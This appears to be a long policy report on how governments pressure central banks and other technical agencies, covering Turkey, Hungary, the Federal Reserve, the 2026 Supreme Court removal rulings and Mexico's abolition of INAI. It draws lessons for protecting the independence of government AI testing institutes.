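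Argentina was the only country recorded as reducing its central bank's legal independence in 2012. President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner had started spending the bank's reserves in 2010, and its governor, Martín Redrado, resigned. The new charter in 2012 replaced the bank's single goal of stable prices with several goals and made it easier for the government to borrow the bank's reserves. A measure based only on the law would therefore have missed the first two years of interference.

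### Does a strong law keep politicians away?

*Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder, 2019) examines how often politicians pressure central banks without changing any law. Binder searched two research firms' regular country reports for phrases such as "political interference" and read more than 500 relevant reports. For each of 118 central banks, in every quarter from 2010, she recorded whether the bank faced no reported pressure, resisted pressure or gave in. In 91% of cases of reported pressure, politicians wanted easier money, which usually means lower interest rates.

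The journal version, *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder, 2021), finds that about 10% of the banks reportedly faced pressure in an average year, and 39% did at least once. Banks with strong legal independence faced it about as often as those with weak independence. In a blog post with the same title, Binder mentions one exception, which is that in lower-income countries, pressure was slightly less frequent where legal independence was stronger.

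A law might still soften the effects of political pressure. If it did, inflation would rise less after pressure on a bank with strong legal protection than after pressure on one with weak protection. De Haan (2025), in *Populism and Central Bank Independence*, reports that Binder found no statistically significant difference. This doesn't prove that the law has no effect, since a modest one could be hard to detect in such data, but it counts against the view that a statute provides most of a bank's protection.

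Inflation also tended to rise after pressure that the bank had reportedly resisted. Binder suggests that people expect higher inflation once they think the bank might give in one day. Government overspending may also explain some of the rise, because a government in trouble may overspend and pressure its central bank at the same time.

Evidence from longer periods is more favorable to legal independence. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque analyzed 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* and found that reforms increasing independence improved both monetary discipline and credibility. This is compatible with Binder's results, because a law can help in the many years when governments broadly respect it and still fail to stop a government that doesn't.

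Populist leaders put more pressure on central banks than other leaders do. In a small comparison of 32 central banks, Binder found reports of pressure about twice as often under populist leaders. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* (Gavin and Manger, 2023) used machine learning to classify more than 9,000 analyst reports and reached a similar conclusion.

Gavin and Manger explain the pattern with a model that political scientists developed for international crises. In the model, a government wants lower interest rates than the central bank does. It could complain in private, but the governor can ignore private complaints because the government risks little by making them. A public attack hurts the government by alarming investors, so the governor has reason to think that a government willing to make one might go further. The governor may then concede a little to avoid losing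 more. A populist government that is willing to accept serious harm from a public conflict can therefore often get its way without changing the law.

In one study, public pressure from populist governments was associated with lower interest rates and higher inflation, while pressure from other governments was not. The most populist governments could get rates lowered by 0.3 percentage points, slightly more than the usual quarter-point change, according to Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central banks to cut rates, paper finds*. However, financial markets could dissuade governments from pressuring central banks at all, as the reputation argument predicts.

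### Dismissals and appointments

The most surprising result from Scheurer and colleagues is that populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a central bank governor before the end of the legal term. Those who think law protects independence could credit the rules that limit dismissal, and those who think reputation protects it could credit governments' fear of investors. De Haan offers a third explanation, that governments don't need to dismiss a governor who already gives them what they want. The concessions that Gavin and Manger found make this plausible, although none of these studies tests the three explanations against each other.

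A government can also wait for the governor's term to end and appoint someone friendlier. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, examined 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They rated each new governor's independence using biographies, international press coverage and survey responses from 262 academic economists. Governors did not become more independent as the laws improved. Where central banks had gained the freedom to set monetary policy, reforms meant to shield the governor from politics were associated with more political appointments.

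The researchers call this a seesaw effect, in which politicians who lose one means of control make more use of another. Populist governments were also more likely to appoint governors with political connections. The seesaw effect was weaker in countries that were joining the European Union or borrowing under an International Monetary Fund (IMF) program, where outsiders could object to a bad choice.

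Under governors one standard deviation more independent than average, inflation was about 0.46 percentage points lower and the chance of a government debt crisis was 4.1 percentage points lower. But Ioannidou and colleagues accept that causation could run the other way, since governments with high inflation and heavy debts may prefer a loyal governor.

*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, an IMF working paper by Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), deals with this problem more directly by classifying 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They first set aside every change that followed clear rules and came without press reports of government displeasure or favoritism. All three then read the news coverage of each remaining case. They excluded departures caused by personal scandals, such as the Swiss governor's 2012 resignation after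 his wife's currency trading came to light. They counted a change as political if short-term political motives drove either the old governor's exit or the new one's appointment. India's 2016 change qualified because Raghuram Rajan left after months of public attacks, even though he completed his term.

By this method, 50 of the 132 changes were political. They made up 48% of changes in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies, and 11 of the 28 economies had none. How well a country's law protected its central bank was almost unrelated to how often such changes happened there.

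The researchers compared countries that had just changed governor with countries that hadn't. After a political change of governor, interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a while. The researchers found no sign that inflation or interest rates were already on a different path beforehand, although the estimates for inflation are imprecise. Forecasters noticed the difference too. When inflation came in one point above forecasts, they raised their expectations for the coming year by 0.79 points under political appointees and 0.36 points under other governors.

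The effect of a political appointment depended largely on the new governor's views. Some political appointees were orthodox, meaning that they kept to conventional tools and stayed out of government finance. Five-year inflation expectations hardly moved after their appointments, but rose by between half a point and one point within two years when the new governor was unorthodox. Political interference therefore seems to do the most lasting damage when the new governor is also willing to abandon the usual methods.

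### Why the studies disagree about populism

In *Populism and Central Bank Independence* (*Journal of Political Institutions and Political Economy*, 2022), Thies found that contemporary populism was not a direct threat to central banks. He argued that earlier researchers had confused populism with nationalism, or with any preference for short-term benefits, and that the usual legal indices of independence barely change over time. He defined populism as setting the people against an elite, and measured independence using a legal index that varies more and the turnover of governors.

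Thies agrees with Scheurer and colleagues about dismissals, so their dispute is mainly about the law. Thies looked at leaders, while Scheurer and colleagues used party rhetoric and separated changes within a country from differences between countries. Because there are so few cuts to legal independence, these choices can easily determine whether a result is statistically significant.

Whether a populist is left-wing or right-wing may also matter. Thies found some evidence that left-wing populism reduces legal independence. Jacome (2026) reports a larger contrast in central bank lending to governments, which many laws restrict. This lending had grown by 300% on average ten years after left-wing populists took office, but it did not grow significantly after right-wing populists did. The results of a study that combines both groups will therefore depend on how many of each it includes.

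Populism may not be the best predictor of attacks on central banks. *Ruling Party Personalism and Central Bank Independence* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examines personalist parties, which exist mainly to serve their leader's career. Politicians in these parties depend on the leader for their jobs, so they rarely object when the leader attacks the central bank. In democracies between 2010 and 2018, the chance of pressure for easier money in a given quarter rose from 1% under parties at the 10th percentile of personalism to 4% under those at the 90th. Populism had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for personalism.

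Populism and personal parties often go together, but not always. Argentina's Peronists are populists whose party no single leader controls, and Senegal's former president Macky Sall led a personal party without being a populist. Frantz and colleagues also studied changes to central bank laws in 101 democracies from 1991 to 2020. Personal parties weakened these laws where courts and legislatures were weak, but had no clear effect where they were strong.

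| Researchers | What they measured | Result for populism |
|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues | Central bank laws | Weaker as populism rises |
| Scheurer and colleagues | Early replacement of governors | No clear difference |
| Gavin and Manger | Public pressure and interest rates | More pressure, lower rates |
| Ioannidou and colleagues | Choice of governors | More political connections |
| Thies | Laws and turnover of governors | Little direct threat |
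| Frantz and colleagues | Pressure for easier money | No separate effect |

Much of the apparent conflict in the evidence arises because studies measure different outcomes. The evidence that populists dismiss central bank governors early is weak, the evidence that they weaken the laws that protect central banks is mixed, and the evidence that they apply pressure and choose friendly governors is fairly strong. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026) add in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* that non-populist governments also apply pressure, and that central banks often change their policies in response.

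### Turkey, Hungary and the United States

Turkey is the clearest exception to the finding on dismissals. Its central bank law scored about 0.9 out of 1 for independence, higher than roughly nine in ten countries, yet Binder found reports of political pressure in 60% of quarters. In July 2019 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed Governor Murat Çetinkaya for refusing to cut them. He dismissed the next governor, Murat Uysal, in November 2020, and Uysal's successor, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, after Ağbal had raised rates to 19%. The lira fell by as much as 15% when markets reopened. The next governor cut rates while inflation was rising, and the official rate of inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Erdoğan changed course only after winning re-election in 2023, when he let a new governor raise rates sharply.

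Hungary's government took control of the central bank without dismissing its governor, so a count of early dismissals would miss this. After Viktor Orbán won a two-thirds majority in 2010, parliament cut Governor András Simor's pay by 75%. It also changed how members joined the bank's rate-setting council and then filled four of the seven seats. In August 2012 those four members outvoted Simor and his two deputies to lower interest rates. Simor served until his term expired in March 2013, when Orbán replaced him with György Matolcsy, the economy minister.

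Hungary had to change a new central bank law in 2012 after the European Commission objected, which fits the finding that outside constraints help. The effect on inflation is harder to judge. Matolcsy cut rates to 0.9% by 2016 while inflation was close to zero, so his early cuts were defensible. Inflation exceeded 25% in January 2023, the highest rate in the EU, but the war in neighboring Ukraine and government spending contributed.

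The US Federal Reserve has so far resisted pressure better. In 2025 President Trump demanded lower interest rates and threatened to dismiss the chair, Jerome Powell. He also tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors, over allegations about her mortgages, which she denied. The law protects governors from dismissal without cause, but de Haan points out that it doesn't expressly protect the chair from losing that position. In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony about building renovations. He called this a pretext for pressuring the Fed on interest rates.

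Trump also used appointments. Stephen Miran joined the board in September 2025 while on leave from his job as a White House economic adviser, and at his first meeting he cast the only vote for a bigger rate cut. Trump then chose Kevin Warsh to succeed Powell as chair. National Memo's *Warsh Case Scenario* (2026) predicted in February that Warsh would be unable to do much damage, because a committee makes the key decisions. Five of the twelve people who vote on interest rates run regional reserve banks and don't owe their jobs to the president.

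Warsh faced his first rate decision in June 2026, amid high inflation (Scripps News, *Warsh faces first big test as Fed chair with markets watching closely*, 2026). Kuttner's *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady* (2026) reports that the committee voted 12–0 against the cut Trump had demanded. Bolhuis and colleagues would probably class Warsh's appointment as political because of the long public quarrel before it, but a political appointee doesn't always do what the president wants.

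Cook kept her seat after the Supreme Court ruled on her case that same month. In October Trump tried again to remove her, which put Warsh under pressure to defend the bank against the president who had chosen him, according to Raw Story's *Trump forces hand-picked Fed chief into brawl* (2026). The Federal Reserve has both strong legal protection and investors who watch it closely, so its resistance doesn't show whether the law or the investors matter more.

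### How markets punish interference

Suppose a ten-year government bond pays 4% a year and investors expect 2% inflation, for a return of about 2% after inflation. The president then threatens the central bank, and investors start to expect 3% inflation. They now need 5% to earn the same return, so the price of a bond with a face value of $100 falls to about $92. Every pension fund that holds these bonds loses money that day. The government also has to offer about 5% on new bonds, which costs it an extra $1 billion a year for every $100 billion it borrows. Foreign investors may sell the currency too, making imports more expensive.

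All this can happen before the central bank changes interest rates. In April 2025, US shares, government bonds and the dollar fell together after Trump attacked Powell and an adviser said the White House was studying whether Trump could fire him. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. Investors were also worried about tariffs, so the attack was probably not the only cause.

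Ioannidou and colleagues measured how bond markets reacted to new central bank governors. In the 11 days around an announcement, bond returns were 0.12% higher for an appointee who was one standard deviation more independent. This effect is small, but investors often know who will be appointed before the announcement, and the effect was larger in countries without an inflation target or euro membership. The International Economic Association's *Silence is golden* describes research in which public demands for low rates backfired by unsettling exchange rates and inflation expectations.

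Market discipline has limits. Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal only four months after a slide in the lira helped bring down Uysal. Investors can make interference damaging to the economy, but they can't stop a leader who is willing to accept that damage. The damage may also come too late to deter a government before an election. Bolhuis and colleagues found that growth picked up after political changes of governor. However, Thomas Drechsel reported in ProMarket that pressure on the Federal Reserve raised inflation strongly and had little effect on economic activity.

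An AI safety institute lacks even the imperfect protection that markets give a central bank. No bond or currency loses value when a minister softens a report about a dangerous model. The developer's shares might rise, since its investors benefit from the softer report at least until something goes wrong. Rival companies would have a reason to object, but they might want the same favor later. Hospitals and banks that use the model bear some of the risk, but they don't know that the original report was more alarming.

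### What carries over to AI testing

The seesaw effect probably carries over to AI institutes. A law that makes the director hard to dismiss but lets one minister choose the director gives that minister a stronger reason to pick a loyalist. A board would reduce that risk, as the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has, but only if its members' terms are staggered. Hungary's government gained a majority on the central bank's council within a year of taking office.

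Binder's finding about banks that resist pressure may apply more strongly to testers. The public can eventually tell from inflation figures whether a central bank held firm. Readers who hear that a minister tried to change a test report have no such check, and may distrust the published version even if the testers refused to change anything. Testers could counter that suspicion only with evidence from before the dispute, such as a dated draft.

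The central bank figures can't be applied to AI institutes, because an interest-rate concession of 0.3 points has no equivalent in a test report and nobody has measured how far pressure shifts an institute's conclusions. The durability of central bank laws is also a poor guide to whether AI institutes will stay independent. Those laws have had decades to gain defenders, and in Europe a treaty supports them, while the AI institutes in Washington and London have no comparable statute.

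The finding that populists rarely dismiss central bank governors early is also weak evidence that AI institutes would stay independent. Populists may hold back because they fear how investors would react, and that fear does not protect the director of an AI institute. They may also leave governors in place because pressure already works, in which case a director who keeps the job may have given in to it.

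## Can US law still protect a testing institute?

Legal protection from dismissal helps a director only if courts will enforce it. That became less likely in the United States on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided two cases about officials President Trump had tried to dismiss. The Court struck down job protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) but upheld it for Federal Reserve governors. An AI testing body doesn't closely resemble either agency, so its supporters have to work out from the justices' reasoning which rule would apply.

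### Two rulings on one day

The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. Five commissioners run it, and a 1914 law let the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and the other Democratic commissioner, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the commissioners' protection from dismissal.

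In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices overruled that precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person. A president can't carry out the laws alone, so subordinates use his power for him, and he must be able to dismiss those he no longer trusts. Voters then know whom to blame when officials use that power badly. Roberts also relied on the first Congress, which debated in 1789 who could dismiss the heads of the new departments and accepted that the president could.

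Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that the Constitution mentions only one method of removal, impeachment. The English Parliament had often limited the Crown's power to dismiss officials, and Congress had been creating protected commissions since 1887 with the cooperation of presidents from both parties. She argued that Congress gave these agencies broad powers because it expected them to keep some distance from the White House. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, shared some of her concern. The agencies still have their powers, he wrote, and a president can now use several of them at once against a business he dislikes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, he also noted, had been independent in practice without ever having a written limit on dismissals, but that custom may now weaken too.

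The second case concerned Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump tried to fire in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the three *Slaughter* dissenters to keep her in office while her lawsuit continued. The majority found that Trump had not given her proper notice of the charges or a chance to answer them. It also held that the governors' protection from dismissal is constitutional, although the government hadn't challenged it. The founders had kept the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, outside presidential control. Alexander Hamilton feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would weaken its credit.

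Hamilton's worry also applies to AI testing, but the majority relied on the particular history of central banking. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, rejected even that justification, arguing that the early banks had no governmental power, while the Federal Reserve regulates much of the economy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two decisions and asked whether history might justify other exceptions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Federal Reserve is the only exception so far, and courts will probably look for founding-era precedents in future cases.

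A founding-era precedent for government testing doesn't help much. A 1792 law created a board, with the Chief Justice as a member, to oversee an annual test of the gold and silver in the Mint's coins. The *Slaughter* dissenters described the board as partly independent. The majority replied that the president could have removed any member from the board, including the Chief Justice.

### Does testing count as executive power?

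Roberts left standing the part of the 1935 precedent under which an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" may still be independent of the president. He didn't define that power, but he said the FTC clearly uses it when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them in court. An institute that tests models with their developers' consent and publishes the results does none of these. Roberts also cited a 1976 decision that treated some investigative and informative powers as help for Congress in its own work.

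The government would have good replies. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, but an agency might also exercise executive power in other ways. *Myers*, the 1926 case he relied on most, concerned a postmaster in Portland, Oregon. Postmasters don't regulate anyone, but the courts have long treated the job as purely executive. A government lawyer could argue that running a federal laboratory is much the same.

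Sotomayor's list of agencies likely to lose their independence includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters. The board recommends safety improvements but can't fine anyone or make companies adopt them, so it is probably the agency on her list most like an AI testing institute. But it can demand documents from companies and write rules that require them to report accidental chemical releases. A court might still protect the independence of a testing institute that had neither power.

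An institute's legal protection may also depend on whom it serves. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". An institute that mainly informs congressional committees would have a better claim to protection than the US center, which works with intelligence agencies and helps carry out the administration's policy.

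### Powers or protection

If Congress lets an institute demand any model above a certain level of capability and fine developers who refuse, the president could probably dismiss its head at will, because the institute would be enforcing a law against private companies. A power to block releases would make the case for presidential control even stronger. If Congress withholds these powers, the head has a better chance of keeping legal protection from dismissal, but a developer that expects a bad result can refuse the test. Congress may therefore be unable to make the institute independent of both the president and the companies.

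The weakest step in this argument is the claim that a power to demand models must be executive. Congressional committees can compel people to hand over information, and the 1976 decision suggests that an agency could gather information on their behalf. But elsewhere in *Slaughter*, Roberts described investigative powers as "quintessentially executive". It is unclear which passage would apply to a power to demand a model solely to report on it to Congress. No court has ruled on such a power for an AI testing body, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court declined to define executive power comprehensively.

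Congress would take a serious risk by giving an institute strong powers and its leaders strong protection from dismissal. When the Supreme Court strikes down a limit on dismissal, it usually leaves the rest of the law in force. The president could then control an institute that Congress had made powerful only because it expected the institute to be independent. Congress could avoid this by writing into the law that the institute loses its power to demand models if a court strikes down the protection.

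Lawmakers could also give testing and enforcement to different bodies. A law might require developers to deposit their models with a tester that cannot punish anyone, and leave enforcement to the Justice Department. A president could still protect a favored company by telling the department not to enforce the law, but the tester would know that a model was missing and could say so publicly. Alternatively, a tester working for Congress could ask a committee to subpoena a model, although developers would probably challenge the subpoena in court.

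Even if the president can dismiss everyone in charge, Congress can regulate how an institute makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to agree, before a commission can act. These rules work well against a regulator that might act too aggressively, but they could make it easier to stop a testing institute from publishing. If a five-member board needed four members to publish a report, the president could block every report by dismissing two members.

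Under a better rule, a testing institute would automatically publish each report on a fixed date unless four of its five members voted to withhold it. If the president dismissed two members, the remaining three couldn't withhold anything. He would need the Senate to confirm a fourth member, and all four would have to vote to withhold the report. The Court has never questioned general rules of procedure for agencies. But a president might argue that a rule forcing his subordinates to publish against his orders is in effect a limit on his executive power.

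### Why a lower rank might help

The US center's head runs a small office inside the Commerce Department, so *Slaughter* doesn't directly decide whether Congress could protect that job. In law, an "inferior officer" is an official who has some executive authority but works under someone who answers to the president. In 1886 the Court held that Congress could limit a department head's power to dismiss such an officer. In 1988 it upheld job protection for an independent counsel who investigated senior officials.

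Before *Slaughter*, the Court described this exception as covering inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. A director who only ran tests and published the results would fit that description fairly well, though the government might argue that managing staff and a budget counts as administration. The director of a minor office could therefore have a stronger claim to protection than the chair of a large commission.

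This claim may not last. Roberts relied on James Madison's "chain of dependence", which runs from the lowest officers up to the president. Sotomayor replied that if the president must control everyone who uses his power, it is hard to see why rank should matter. The government's lawyer had accepted at the hearing that its argument extended to inferior officers. The law firm Jones Day (2026) also thinks the decision could lead to claims about inferior officers.

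If Congress can still protect a director, that protection will depend heavily on the wording of the law. The Supreme Court explained in Cook's case that a term of years with no limit on dismissal sets only the longest time an official may serve. A law that gave the US center's director an eight-year term but didn't limit dismissal would let the commerce secretary dismiss that director at any time.

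A fixed term combined with a for-cause rule gives an official much more protection. The Court held that such an official must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Trump's social media post, which said "Cook must resign, now!!!" and linked to an article, did not meet this requirement. The justices took the requirement from 1901 and 1903 cases that did not involve central banks, so it could also help an AI testing director whose for-cause protection was valid. A director facing dismissal after an embarrassing report could demand written reasons, and a judge might let the director stay in office during the lawsuit. The commerce secretary might still win, but outsiders would have time to ask what was in the report.

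### The people who run the tests

Ordinary civil service law protects career staff below the director. An agency can normally dismiss them only for reasons such as misconduct or poor performance, and they can appeal. New employees generally get these rights in full only after one or two years. An established tester at the US center therefore has stronger legal protection than the center's director.

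The law's protection doesn't cover jobs that involve making or advocating policy. Gorsuch cited a 2026 regulation that extends this exception to tens of thousands more positions. Someone who writes test software probably doesn't make policy, but a manager who chooses which risks to study or drafts national standards might. The executive branch decides which jobs to classify this way, so a tester can't be certain of keeping the protection. A tester who has lost it may be less willing to argue over the wording of a report.

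The appeals process is also less secure than it was. Federal employees appeal dismissals to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president could once fire only for cause. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep one member, Cathy Harris, out of office while she challenged her dismissal. A tester fired for political reasons might therefore have to appeal to board members who could be fired for the same reasons.

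Some scholars see a much broader threat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, thought the ruling could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees. The majority didn't go that far, and the older decisions that support civil service protection remain in force. Sotomayor expects years of uncertainty about those decisions at best.

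### Legal homes outside the department

Congress could also move AI testing out of the Commerce Department. Under each alternative, the president could no longer dismiss the institute's head, but someone else could still cut the budget or stop a report.

| Legal home | Who can dismiss the head? | Who can cut the money? | Who can silence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, as now | The commerce secretary | Congress; the department, within limits | The secretary or the White House |
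| An agency of Congress, like the Government Accountability Office | Congress | Congress | Congress, by changing its duties |
| A contracted research center | The organization that runs it | Congress or the sponsoring department | The department, through the contract |
| A private body with a public charter | Its own board or members | Donors and customers | Its board; companies that refuse access |

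An agency of Congress fits most easily with *Slaughter*. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, serves a 15-year term. Congress can remove the head by impeachment, or for stated reasons by a resolution that needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. But the Court ruled in 1986 that, because Congress controls the office, its head couldn't exercise executive power. A testing agency built the same way could report on a dangerous model but couldn't fine its developer.

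Congress wouldn't be a neutral overseer either. Roberts argued that officials who escape the president's control often become more dependent on legislators. A committee chair whose district was about to get a large data center might want to suppress a bad report as much as a commerce secretary would. Congress closed its own technology office in 1995. The president would still control the intelligence agencies, which could stop sharing secrets with the testers.

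An agency labeled part of Congress may still count as executive. In May 2025 Trump tried to fire Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office inside the Library of Congress, a day after her office released a draft report on training AI with copyrighted work. The president appoints the Librarian of Congress, and the Copyright Office administers copyright law, which applies to private people, so the government could argue that the office's work is executive. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Supreme Court let Perlmutter stay in office during her lawsuit without deciding who was right. A new testing body would more clearly belong to Congress if congressional leaders appointed its head and it had no regulatory duties.

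If the institute were a contracted research center, its director would not be on the government payroll. RAND and the non-profit MITRE already run several such centers for federal departments. No president can dismiss a center's director directly, but the sponsoring department assigns the work and reviews the arrangement at least every five years. The department can usually end the contract early, and it may insist on approving publications. Congress could require the contract to guarantee publication, since a department that disliked bad news would have little reason to offer this.

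A private body with a public charter would have the most freedom to publish. The National Academy of Sciences has had one since 1863. The charter obliges it to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report" on scientific subjects when a department asks, and its members choose their own leaders. Roberts mentioned the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as chartered bodies that plainly don't hold executive power. An academy for AI testing would still need companies to provide their models. Congress couldn't solve that problem by giving the academy a regulator's powers and calling it private. In 2010 the Court treated the audit board created after Enron as part of the government, although the law called it a non-profit corporation, and struck down part of its members' protection from removal.

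A charter can also expire. Private shareholders chose 20 of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States, so President Andrew Jackson couldn't dismiss them. In 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend its charter, refusing "to make the rich richer and the potent more powerful" at the expense of farmers and laborers, and easily won re-election. The next year he ordered federal deposits removed from the bank, and when his treasury secretary refused, Jackson replaced him with someone who would do it. A testing academy would be harder to destroy this way if its charter had no end date and most of its money came from outside the government.

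## What happened to regulators and statistics offices under attack

The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research office in the US Agriculture Department, is a closer precedent for an AI testing institute than the bank that Jackson destroyed. The bank held the government's money, whereas an AI testing institute has only its findings. The bureau's cotton price forecasts annoyed members of Congress, and southern conservatives resented how one of its Mississippi surveys had touched on race. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, his agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and divided its work between two other services.

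### How long do agencies last?

Government agencies are terminated more often than people think. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tracked 426 US federal agencies created since 1946 and found that 251 (59%) had been terminated by the end of 1997. He counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared, or if it changed its name, location and functions. The work usually continued elsewhere in government.

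Changes of power were one of the main reasons agencies ended. An agency was 67% more likely to end in a given year if the president came from a different party than the president who had overseen its creation. The risk more than tripled if one party had controlled the White House and Congress when the agency began and the other party now controlled both. For example, an agency that normally has a 3% chance of ending each year would have an 89% chance of lasting four years. That chance would fall to 81% under a president from the other party, and to 65% after a complete change of power.

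*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) finds that agencies lasted longer when Congress had shielded them from the president. It estimates that an agency exempt from the White House's normal budget review has almost a 60% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 20% for other agencies. Fixed terms for leaders made less difference (35% with them, 25% without). A rule that both parties must have seats more than doubled the chance of lasting 50 years, and creation by statute instead of executive action added 20 to 30 percentage points.

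Other things being equal, an agency run by a single administrator was about three times as likely to last 50 years as one run by a commission. Commissions did much better when their members had fixed terms and came from both parties.

Lewis thinks insulated agencies last because a president can't pull them far from what Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to close them. If he is right, these protections do little against a hostile Congress. Legislators may also insulate the agencies they already intend to defend, so some of those agencies might have lasted anyway. The US center has none of the protections he studied, and H.R. 9363 would give it only one, a basis in statute. His data leave out research institutions and very small offices, so his percentages may not apply to the center.

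James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied the UK's executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those in the news. Meeting performance targets did not protect an agency, but relying less on the government's budget gave it some protection. The replacements performed no better than the agencies that were closed.

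### Control without closure

A government can keep an agency open but replace its staff, which survival figures don't capture. *A costly commitment* (Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni, 2024) studies such changes in more than 8,000 Italian municipalities. It compares places where a populist candidate for mayor narrowly won with places where one narrowly lost, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Under populist mayors, more senior managers left, mostly because they were forced out, and the share of managers with a degree fell by about 13 percentage points. Italian mayors can let temporary contracts lapse and push out permanent managers by giving them lesser jobs.

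A government can also leave an agency's staff alone and ignore them. This happened in some of the six Latin American countries where Requejo Domínguez and colleagues studied COVID-19 kits containing ivermectin. Mexico's president scored highest for populist rhetoric, at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2. His government had put the medicines regulator under a deputy health minister in 2020, and the regulator played no part in the decision to hand out kits. Argentina's president wanted kits too, but the regulator and a separate body that assesses treatments opposed them, and the national government didn't distribute any.

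Peru's president had a populism score of only 0.14, yet his government overruled the country's medical associations, and two scientists were dismissed after a dispute over advice against ivermectin. Costa Rica's regulator was part of the health ministry, but the ministers there chose to follow the evidence. The researchers concluded that autonomy seemed to work best when technical agencies had a formal role in the decision. However, they based their populism scores on leaders' speeches, which may differ considerably from how those leaders govern.

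### Mexico's constitutional amendment

Five well-known attacks show in more detail how governments attack these agencies and what happens afterward. These cases can't show how often attacks succeed, because they are well known for being dramatic, and nobody would write a case study about a minister who quietly persuaded a statistics office to change a definition. Among the attackers, Mexico's Andrés Manuel López Obrador, Argentina's Kirchners and Donald Trump fit the usual definition of populists, but the US Republicans of 1995 mainly wanted to cut spending, and Britain's Liz Truss wanted to cut taxes quickly.

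Mexico's transparency institute, INAI, could order public bodies to release documents. Mexico wrote INAI's autonomy into the constitution in 2014, which is about the strongest legal protection a country can offer. A second body, Coneval, measured poverty and judged whether social programs worked.

López Obrador, a left-wing president who took office in 2018, began with appointments. Coneval sometimes contradicted his account of events, and he replaced its director in July 2019, according to Mexico News Daily. In 2023 he vetoed two new commissioners for INAI, and the Senate named no others. INAI was then one member short of the five it needed to meet, so it couldn't rule on appeals for almost five months, until the Supreme Court let it proceed with four.

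In February 2024 he proposed abolishing both bodies and five others. Wilson Center's *Reevaluating Autonomy* lists his government's reasons as democratic legitimacy, political bias and cost. Former transparency officials and business groups had objected to an earlier version of the plan, according to Mexico News Daily's *Critics see setback for democracy in elimination of autonomous agencies*. But his party and its allies won large majorities in that year's elections and controlled most state legislatures. Mexico News Daily's *Goodbye INAI* reported that the Senate approved the amendment by 86 votes to 42, exactly the two-thirds it required. The amendment took effect on 21 December 2024 under his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, according to International IDEA's *Transparency watchdog and other autonomous bodies are abolished* (2024).

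Mexico used to have 33 autonomous transparency bodies, one federal and one for each state. More than 270 authorities now do their work, according to *El nuevo modelo de acceso a la información pública en México* (Salvatierra and Guevara, 2026). The main federal authority is part of the anti-corruption ministry, and others are part of the branches of government whose refusals to release information they review. A 2025 law raised the number of grounds for secrecy from 13 to 17. One of the new grounds is harm to the "interest of the State", which no law defines. People who lose an appeal can go to court, but they may need to pay a lawyer.

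The effects so far are hard to measure. ARTICLE 19's *El rediseño y la judicialización del derecho de acceso a la información* (2026) compares the eight months before April 2025 with the eight months after. Information requests fell by 23%, from 582,415 to 451,082, and the share that authorities threw out rose from 1.3% to 3.6%. The share of cases in which they declared information secret stayed at about 0.4%. The government platform that supplied these figures contained test entries and gave conflicting counts of complaints. The two periods also cover different months of the year, which may account for some of the fall in requests.

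Coneval's work fared better. It went to the national statistics institute, INEGI, which kept its own constitutional autonomy, although its president had served in López Obrador's cabinet. LatinNews' *In brief* (2025) reported that INEGI took over in July 2025 and promised to follow "the principles of independence, objectivity, technical rigour". INEGI published its first poverty figures the next month. The Consorcio por la Medición y la Evidencia, a group of Mexican research organizations, praised INEGI's professionalism in *El Consorcio propone mantener la colaboración con INEGI* (2025), and asked it to explain how changes to survey questions about health care and water had affected comparisons with earlier years.

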